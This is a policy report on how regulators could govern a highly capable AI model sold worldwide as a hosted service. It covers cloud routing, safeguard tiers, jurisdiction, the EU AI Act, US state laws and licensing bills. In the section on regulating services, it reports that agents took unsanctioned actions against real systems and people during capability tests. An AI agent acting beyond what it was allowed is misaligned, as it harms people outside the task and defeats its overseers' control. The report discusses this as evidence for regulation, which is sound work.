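# How regulators could govern one highly capable AI model used worldwide as a shared service

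## What a worldwide AI model service consists of

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can write text, answer questions, produce computer code and do many other tasks without being trained for each one. The European Union's AI Act defines such a model partly by its "significant generality" and its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). A few companies train the most capable of these models. Many of these companies don't give out copies of the model but run it in data centres and let people use it over the internet, in most countries at once.

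That makes the service awkward to regulate. The company, the machines and the users are often in different countries, and one decision by the company or its government can change or end the service for everybody. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to switch off two of them for all customers worldwide.

ChatGPT, the assistant of the US company OpenAI, shows how large such a service can be. OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (Mesazhi, *Sa njerëz e shfrytëzojnë ChatGPT gjatë javës?*), and by December more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to figures IT之家 compiled from OpenAI's disclosures (*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026),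 so its weekly use grew twelvefold in under three years. Google reports about a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta reported more than a billion monthly users for Meta AI in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* gives both figures and warns against comparing monthly counts with OpenAI's weekly one.

The number of people who use Anthropic's models is harder to determine. Mediasat reports that the company disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026. That June, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The figures could both be true if "customers" excludes people who use Claude for free or inside another company's product. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, and Anthropic was arguing with the government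 at the time, so the larger figure probably counts everyone who had access to the model, whether or not they used it.

### The parts

A worldwide AI model service is built around the model's *weights*, the numbers (usually billions) that the model learns in training. The weights and the model's design together make up the working model, and anyone who has both can run it. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and controls its weights. A *hosted model* stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, while users send requests and receive answers. *Inference* is the process of producing an answer.

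What a user gets depends on the model's weights and on the standing instructions, safeguards and tools that the developer adds to them. A *version* is one fixed combination of all these, as available to users at a given time. Fable 5 uses one set of instructions on Anthropic's own website and apps, but a business that connects the model to its own product can write different ones, which makes a second version on the same weights. Versions are also replaced over time. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Claude Fable 5* gives the model's release date as June 9, 2026, already lists it as "legacy" beside its successor, Fable 5.1, and puts its retirement no earlier than June 9, 2027.

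*Safeguards* are the filters, refusal training, monitoring and account checks that limit what users can get from a model. The two models affected by the June order, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, show how much depends on them. At launch, Anthropic described the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check traffic for likely misuse. They looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier caught such a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, and the user was told of the switch. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

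Anthropic gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It planned another version for a few biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. One set of weights therefore yields at least three products, which differ in their filters and in who may log in. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions where no filter is triggered. Regulators should therefore treat the widely sold product as also having the capability that worries people, with a filter restricting its use.

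An *agent* is a model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code runner. OpenAI's "dots", for example, are agents that run all the time and act without a prompt. Each dot watches the user's email and calendar for changes and browses websites on its own cloud computer. It can also sign in to accounts with the user's permission and pay for purchases once the user confirms them. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad answers do harm when a person acts on them, an agent can act on a bad answer itself.

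The developer often reaches users through a *deployer*, an organisation that builds the model into its own product or work. Deployers can also operate worldwide. Anthropic announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an IT company, will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and build Claude products for banks and public bodies.

In this report, the *home country* is the one whose law most directly binds the developer, which is the United States for OpenAI and Anthropic. A *user country* is one where people use the model but whose authorities do not control the developer. The servers can be in either kind of country.

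### One request, from Sweden and back

Suppose an employee of a Swedish insurer types a question about a claim into an assistant that a Swedish software firm built on Fable 5. The two Swedish firms are invented, but Anthropic and Amazon describe the technical arrangements in their documentation.

The software firm is the deployer. It picks the model, writes the instructions sent with the question, and decides which files the model may open. Swedish and EU law bind both that firm and the insurer directly. American law affects the two firms mostly indirectly, through the terms their American suppliers attach to the service.

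The firm buys access through Amazon Bedrock rather than connecting to Anthropic's servers. Bedrock is a service on which Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers models from several developers. When Fable 5 came out, AWS offered it on Bedrock in two of its regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, so the request can enter AWS in Stockholm. Both Swedish and American authorities have leverage at this step, because the data centre is in Sweden and the company that owns it is American.

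A request that enters Bedrock in Stockholm may be processed elsewhere. Depending on the model, a customer can keep requests in one region, confine them to a geography such as the EU, or let them go to supported regions anywhere in the world. The worldwide setting costs about 10% less than the geographic one, according to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, and AWS's published sample code for Fable 5 includes it. A deployer that considers only price, or copies the sample code, will therefore let its requests leave Europe. Deployers can also block worldwide routing, so a Swedish regulator who wants requests to stay nearby should approach the deployer.

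If the request goes to Virginia, AWS machines there run a copy of Anthropic's weights to produce the answer. American law governs the building and the company that operates it, and Sweden has no direct power over this step.

The answer travels back to Stockholm and appears in the software firm's product on the employee's screen, but a Swedish investigator would find the records of the exchange in two places. The log entries stay in the Stockholm region, where the request began. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the text of the question and answer stays where it was processed, in this case Virginia, for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review it.

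AWS does this reviewing because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, but Anthropic does not receive the text. In June 2026, customers still had to let the text go to Anthropic, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported at the time. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that this exposed European data to the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Moving the review to AWS does little to address his objection, because AWS is also an American company. The move shows that the path the text takes can change quickly while the model's weights stay the same.

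Anthropic runs none of the machines on this route but has final control over it. On June 12, after the US order arrived, it asked AWS to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. The order required US permission before any foreign national, wherever they were, could use the two models, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The Swedish insurer would have lost its assistant through a letter between two parties in America, with no Swedish authority involved.

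Other routes divide the control differently. AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic operates the models and handles the data, while AWS only checks identities and sends the bill, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. A firm that connects to Anthropic directly has even less control over where the model runs. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, the model may run in any available geography by default, and the only alternative is to keep it in the United States, which costs 10% more. Stored data stays in the United States either way. A deployer that requires processing in Europe has to use a cloud company.

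A worldwide AI service can run on machines in its users' own country. Since August 2026, AWS has offered two OpenAI models in India, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, with a setting that keeps all processing inside the country (*Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India*, 2026). A machine needs a model's weights to run it, so copies of these models' weights must be in India. India therefore has machines within its reach that hold the models, although American companies still decide what runs on them. This is an exception to the common view, stated by Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, that the weights of such models never leave US territory and only access to them crosses borders. That view may be right about many other models. eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India* points out that local processing does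 not by itself satisfy Indian data-protection or industry rules.

### How far the service is one system

A worldwide AI model service runs many copies of the model's weights in many buildings, and several rival companies each have their own service. People sometimes call such a service "a single global system", which is physically inaccurate. A more useful question is what all users of one model have in common.

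Products built on the model share its weights, including any fault in them. If somebody in Lagos finds a way to trick the model itself into giving dangerous help, the same weakness exists in Lima, though whether it does any harm there depends on the filters and on what people use the product for. The products also share an update process. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the manual for businesses that build on Claude, a deployer can name up to three substitute models for requests that the filters decline, or leave the choice to Anthropic's default. Anthropic can change that default at any time, and every product that relies on it then changes too, even if deployers don't edit their code.

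They also share an owner. The best-supported part of the "single system" idea is that one company can withdraw a hosted model everywhere. Anthropic did this in June, though it needed AWS to act on Bedrock, and its other models kept running.

People who use the same model do not all get the same service. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has testing software that can automatically switch to an older model when the first one refuses, but only on Anthropic's own channel. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the software ignores this setting on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's manual lists one more supported route, a version on Google's cloud that Anthropic manages itself. Elsewhere, the deployer has to program the retry. The same question can therefore get an answer from an older model on one route and only a refusal on another, so testing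 one route does not show a regulator how the others behave.

Tools vary by place too. OpenAI's dots came to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland later than to other regions, and their payment function works only in the United States for now. The same weights serve people who write in Swedish and Hindi, but a test in one language does not show how the model or its filters behave in the other. Local law also differs at every step of the path, so two deployers with identical technology can have different legal obligations to their users.

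Use varies most of all. Wang and colleagues list hiring, lending, children's stories, legal drafting and computer code among the uses of such models, each with its own risks, and argue that rules aimed at the model itself will be broad and shallow. This is a good argument against treating the service as one risk, but a weaker one against treating it as one point of failure. Neither a rule about hiring software nor a rule about insurance would have kept the Swedish insurer's assistant running in June.

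All of this applies to hosted models. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which removes most of these controls. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines, remove the filters, train it further and ignore updates. The developer can close its own service but cannot recall the copies. Reddie notes that US export rules have so far not restricted such models, because nobody can contain them in practice after release.

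A model of one kind can also be used to make a model of the other. Anthropic put distillation on Fable 5's list of blocked requests because a competitor could use the answers to train a model nearly as capable and then release it without the safeguards. Much of Fable 5's capability would then be in a model that no one could switch off, even though Fable 5's own weights had never left Anthropic's servers.

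## Deciding what to regulate and who has authority

Suppose a small company trains a model on Fable 5's answers, a method called distillation, and publishes the weights. A law limited to the largest developers would not cover this company, and a law limited to hosted services would not cover the published model. A law that regulates models by the amount of computing used in training might not cover it either, because distillation usually takes far less. A law about uses would apply only once somebody used the model for something the law covers.

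A regulator therefore has to decide early whether its rules are about the model, the company, the hosted service or the use. In practice it makes this choice once for the law's *trigger*, which determines who the law covers, and again for its *duties*, which determine what they must do. The two choices can differ. For example, a law can apply to any company that has trained one very large model, and then regulate how that company vets its staff.

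### Model, company, service or use

The argument for regulating the model is that its dangerous abilities come from training, and every product built on it inherits them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, add that examining any single application doesn't reveal these abilities. A developer can also repair a fault in the weights once, while most of its thousands of deployers can't repair it.

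Lawmakers have mostly decided which models to regulate by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This worked well while developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that larger pretraining runs required huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which regulators could track, and that the amount of compute roughly predicted how capable the model would be.

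That link has since weakened. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates this with SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The same month, OpenAI released o1, and much of its improvement came from a later stage of training and from extra computing while answering. The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

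A law that regulates models by the amount of computing used to train them has to specify what counts. Training runs fail and restart, and developers use one model to write training data for another. Two states could easily disagree about whether to include all that computing. A law based on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

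Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company than the model. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky when the bank's own processes fail. Regulators can approve a drug itself because a pill that has already shipped does not become riskier if its maker gets careless. A hosted model is closer to a bank's product, since its developer keeps changing it.

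A rule that applies to the company also covers dangers outside any model, such as an employee who sabotages the safety systems or a thief who steals a training method. It avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. The developer would report at regular intervals on new capabilities it had found in anything it was training or running, and would disclose major decisions between reports.

The most obvious way for a company to avoid the rule is to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have tests for this in banking and labour law, and that so few companies work at this level that such a split would be easy to spot. If small developers well behind the leaders gained dangerous capabilities, the rule would not cover them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem.

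One of their arguments against computing thresholds also applies to their own $1 billion threshold. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing, they probably let it do so with less money, so that threshold can become outdated too. It should do so more slowly, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. But if a model gives real help with a biological weapon, the size of the company that trained it hardly matters, so a rule about that capability should have no minimum company size.

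In other cases, the use matters more than the model or the company. Suppose the Swedish insurer lets its assistant recommend which claims to refuse, and the recommendations are unfair to older customers. This could happen even if Anthropic has done everything right. Wang and colleagues offer a practical reason to regulate the use, which is that evaluators can test it. To test a program that only scores loan applications, an evaluator can hold back some past applications, run them through the program and count the mistakes. A general-purpose model has no single job to test, and its results on broad abilities such as reasoning are a poor guide to how well it will assess insurance claims.

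Use rules can apply very broadly, though. HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm picks who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, and by their own account the bill exempted small businesses that merely use AI, but the concern still applies to large employers. Use rules can also require too much of deployers. An insurer, for example, has little chance of noticing that a model has learned to deceive its users.

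Laws seldom regulate the hosted service itself. Only two of the 52 legal definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected describe a service. Yet a service rule suits a case like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where one set of weights gives different customers very different abilities. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* similarly argues that general-purpose AI is more of a service than a product and fits badly into the EU's product-style law. However, a service rule misses what happens outside the service. In July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and two developers described agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. A rule limited to what customers receive would not have covered them.

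For a model hosted worldwide, the company that provides it looks like the best place to start regulating. There are few such companies, and they control the weights, the filters and the updates. Regulators would still need a rule on the most dangerous capabilities that applies to developers of any size, and ordinary rules on lending, insurance and hiring that apply to whoever uses the model.

### Grounds for authority

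A regulator must also show why its law applies to a given company. It may have a good legal claim that it can't enforce, or it may control a data center without having a law governing what happens inside.

The home country, where the developer has its *seat*, is in the strongest position because its authorities can reach the company's managers, bank accounts and, usually, the model's weights. The June order worked this way and required only one letter to Anthropic. User countries have no vote on whether or how the home country uses this power.

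A country has power over *servers* on its soil. Sweden, for example, can send inspectors into a data centre in Stockholm. But a cloud company can often route requests to another country within seconds, so enforcement may only move the work abroad. The host country may also have few users and little reason to act.

*Users* give a country authority over the people and firms that use the model there. This is the practical route for most governments, since they can't license or tax a developer abroad. The survey by Schwab and colleagues has many examples. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issues AI guidance to the banks it licenses, and a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Japan sets testing requirements for generative AI that the government buys. Under India's 2026 rules for online intermediaries, a platform can lose its protection from liability. All of these measures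 affect the developer only through its customers.

The *place of harm* matters when the victim is in a different country from the user and the provider. If a person in Brazil uses an American model to break into a Kenyan hospital's computers, Kenya has a natural claim to authority even if nobody in Kenya uses the model. But this claim arises only after the harm has happened, and investigators still have to trace the harm to a user and a model.

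A law can also attach duties to *placing a model on the market*. Anyone who offers the model in the country must then meet the law's conditions, wherever the company and its machines are. This lets a regulator act before any harm occurs, and it lets countries where the model is used regulate a foreign developer directly. The approach depends on the developer wanting access to the market enough to comply.

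### The EU AI Act

The EU has gone furthest in basing its authority on whether a model is offered in its market. Article 2 of its AI Act covers providers (usually the developers) that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether or not they have an office in the EU. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must generally appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there. For AI systems, the finished products built on models, the Act also covers foreign providers and deployers when people in the EU use the system's output.

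Under the Act, a general-purpose model must be general, competent at many tasks, and usable in many kinds of product. In an early set of answers on these rules, the European Commission said that a model for text or images alone can qualify if it is flexible enough. It also said that different stages of a model's development do not count as different models. This makes models easier to count, but new instructions or filters can change what users get even when the model legally stays the same.

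Providers of all general-purpose models must document them and have a policy on copyright. Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, roughly those capable enough to do serious damage across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. Providers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Whether these duties apply therefore depends mostly on the model, though several of them concern how the company works.

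The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National authorities still do much of the work on AI systems. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists these powers and reports that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". Early enforcement may therefore take place largely in private.

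If talks with a company fail, the European Commission has considerable powers to evaluate its model. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code and access to the machines that host it. It may also ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and may make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, after checking their ties to the company over at least the previous 12 months.

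Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens fine proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and it has made an initial finding that the company has broken the Act.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure sets the cap for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

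EU officials still have no power to enter a data centre in Virginia, so they depend on the company to give them access. It will do so because it fears the fine or the loss of European customers. The Commission also needs staff who can use that access well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030.

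The Act leaves most of the detailed rules on systemic risk to a voluntary code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it. Schwab and colleagues point out that companies may use the code as evidence of compliance, but it gives them no legal presumption of compliance. Only formal European standards could do that, and none existed for general-purpose models when Schwab and colleagues wrote.

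### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have very similar laws on the most capable models. California adopted its act, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and an amendment in March 2026 brought it into line with California's (IAPP, *The New Frontier*). The Illinois legislature sent SB 315 to the governor in June 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it a close copy of the other two.

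California's law bases its duties on both the model and the company. It defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its fuller duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*. These large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents. New York's act covers only "large frontier developers".

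The EU presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, while California does not count it as a frontier model. A startup that trains a much bigger model can face the EU's heavier duties without being subject to California's fuller ones.

The penalties are also far smaller. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* lists maximum fines of $1 million in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Bad publicity or a lawsuit probably matters more than these fines to a company with billions in revenue.

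CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also centre on published safety frameworks. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* suggests that the states could set a national standard by default, but warns that the federal government may challenge or override state AI laws. If it does, much of American law on these models could disappear with no federal law to replace it.

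### What other countries have

Most countries have nothing comparable. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions with no leading-edge AI developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil, Japan and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official legal texts for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, testing models, setting prohibitions and detecting breaches, and reporting incidents. They used AI models to help extract and translate the rules, checked each entry against the original text, and had outside experts review the results. They also recorded each case where a completed search found nothing.

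They found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines and strategies. Only 85 of these provisions, or 22%, are binding. The EU has 26 of the binding ones and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. Of the 136 provisions on testing, six are binding, and two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's Act and the other is in South Korea's. (The paper's abstract credits only the EU with a binding duty of this kind, which contradicts its own count.)

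The survey also lists 144 public bodies with some role in AI. Nearly half have enforcement powers, but almost all of those are older bodies set up for other purposes. Of the 31 that exist specifically for AI, only four have such powers, and one of those four has only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

These numbers probably understate what governments can do in practice. The researchers coded legal texts rather than behaviour, and left out defence and national security. A Japanese expert told them that companies there treat ministry guidance as an order. The sample isn't representative, and the categories come partly from EU law, which helps the EU score well. But the gap between the EU and everyone else is too large for the categories alone to explain.

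Differences between these laws give developers some choice over which rules they face. South Korea also has a computing threshold, but it is 10^26 operations and applies only if the model meets two further conditions. A model can therefore have heavy duties in the EU, no comparable duties in South Korea, and only voluntary guidance in Japan. The EU's rules apply only to models placed on the EU market, so a developer can also lawfully avoid them by holding a model back from that market. Companies can stagger launches, as OpenAI did when it released dots in the European Economic Area later than in other regions, but this doesn't show that regulation was the reason for the delay.

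How far a strict law in one jurisdiction protects people elsewhere is disputed. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph (2026), who argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full safety paperwork only to European customers, because the paperwork is cheap compared with the model. They contrast this with Iradukunda's (2025) earlier argument that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would cost too much. Both can be right about different duties. If a duty leads the developer to retrain the weights, users everywhere get the change. The developer can more easily vary filters and documents by country, and much of the safety of a service like Fable 5 comes from its filters.

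The table below applies the five grounds to an invented case in which an American developer runs its model on rented servers in India and sells access to a bank in Sweden.

| Ground | Who can claim authority | What they can reach | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's seat | United States | The company, its managers and its weights | Sweden and India have no say in the decision |
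| Servers | India | The data centre and the copy of the weights in it | The developer can move the work to another country |
| Users | Sweden and the EU | The bank, and how it uses the model | Neither the bank nor its supervisor can change the model |
| Place of harm | Sweden, or any other country where a victim lives | The person or firm that caused the harm, if investigators can trace it | Authorities usually act after the damage |
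| Placing on the market | The European Commission | The developer, through demands for access, fines and limits on sale in the EU | The developer can leave the EU market |

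## Licensing a model before release

A hosted model can reach users in most countries on its first day, so a regulator may want to examine it before release. The case for doing so is stronger if the developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them. In September 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, declined to back a bipartisan Senate bill as a first step because much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back", he said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*. Republicans quoted in the same article wanted to let companies compete first and feared too much government.

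### From registration to a charter

The lightest measure is *registration*, in which a developer tells the government that it or its model exists. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), one of Warner's bills, would require developers to enter each frontier model in a government registry before offering it at home or abroad. Developers could contest whether a model belongs there. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would register companies instead of models. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would file their owners, offices and contact people with the Commerce Department every year. Those that didn't would pay $10,000 for each day they ran a frontier model without filing. Registration would let officials know whom to contact about a model, but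 it wouldn't make the model safer.

*Advance notice* adds information about the particular model. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish a report on each new frontier model, with its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any risk assessments. The report would inform the public, but developers could publish it at the moment of release, which would leave a regulator no time to object. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that an earlier draft of this reporting requirement largely matched recent state laws.

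*Testing before release* gives the government access to the model for a fixed period. Warner's bill would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, access at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then offer security advice, but the developer could ignore it, and the bill's testing rules wouldn't let the NSA stop the release.

Under a *licence for each model*, the developer may not release a model until the government approves it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would require this for every advanced model, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. An older bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes close by making testing by the Energy Department a condition of deployment, according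 to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a weaker draft that other senators were negotiating in September, which would let a developer release a model unless the government blocked it.

A *charter* gives a company permission to exist as an AI business. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act borrows the idea from national bank charters. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, a new federal authority would approve smaller ones, and every charter would need renewal after ten years. Under the conditions described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. Its board would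 include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and its executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would also need their own approval before release.

A charter can address problems that no test of a model would find, such as a safety officer whom the board ignores. But Congress would be voting on whether individual companies survive, which invites lobbying and political revenge. Jayapal's proposal doesn't yet define "AI company", so it isn't clear whether a bank that trains its own model would need a charter.

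| Design | What it involves | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | In force |
| White House accord | Voluntary internal controls and an outside auditor | Signed, with no legal force |
| FRONTIER Act | Company registration, a report on each model, outside assessment of the largest developers | House bill, under revision |
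| Secure AI Development Act | Model registration and NSA access at least 21 days before release | Senate bill |
| AI Safety Board bill | Access 45 days before release | Senate bill |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Federal approval of each advanced model, and a company charter | Bill in both chambers |
| National AI Charter Act | A company charter, and approval of each high-risk system | Published outline, no bill text |

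### What the United States does now

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 comes closest to a national system of review. He had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order cut the limit to 30 days, which BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies as one of two notable changes.

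The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up the process, including a classified test of what models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director uses the test to decide which models are "covered". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help it choose the trusted partners who get the model next. Under the order's terms, the section creating this process does not authorise mandatory licensing.

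The order is limited in two ways. The 30 days count back from the model's release to trusted partners, not to the public, although Mondaq and others describe the order as providing for a review before public release. The test for whether a model is "covered" is based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

According to press reports summarised by Mondaq, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations, while officials looked into security concerns. By August AWS was selling two GPT-5.6 models in India, so the restriction did not last long for at least those two. When Mondaq wrote, the government had not published the procedures, standards or definitions for its voluntary reviews.

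Such a request is hard to call voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. According to Mondaq, the company had shown the government its new model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on it anyway. A developer that remembers this will hesitate to refuse a request, but it has also learned that cooperating gives no protection afterwards. In the United States in 2026, the alternative to licensing was closer to an unwritten licence, with no public standard or deadline, than to the freedom to release that many arguments against licensing assume.

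The White House accord of 29 September adds little to this. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Courts cannot enforce it. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. That criticism applies to the accord, though a company that breaks a public promise may damage its reputation.

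### The bills after the midterm elections

None of the bills in the table had become law by the start of December. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act together, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July version would displace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, while her new version would displace only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules.

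The AI Safety Board bill is formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Warner introduced it with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill of Warner's in the Senate around the end of September, and he promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

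In November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts bills on frontier model safety but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. The main obstacle is the president, who suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A strict licence looks unlikely to win that many, though mandatory testing with no power to block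 a release might.

### What triggers a licence, and what the developer hands over

No country surveyed in this report licenses general-purpose models individually, so a regulator that wanted to would have to build a procedure from parts of these proposals.

Licensing would begin with a trigger that determines which models need a license. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. It counts later rounds of training as well as the first, which partly fixes the weakness that OpenAI's o1 exposed. But the official in charge could only raise the threshold, not lower it as training becomes more efficient.

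Warner's Secure AI Development Act defines the models it covers by capability instead. It covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This addresses the danger more directly, but it is circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. A workable trigger would probably combine capability with scale. Developers above a compute or spending threshold would always submit their models for a short screening test, and other developers would have to do so once their own results showed a listed capability.

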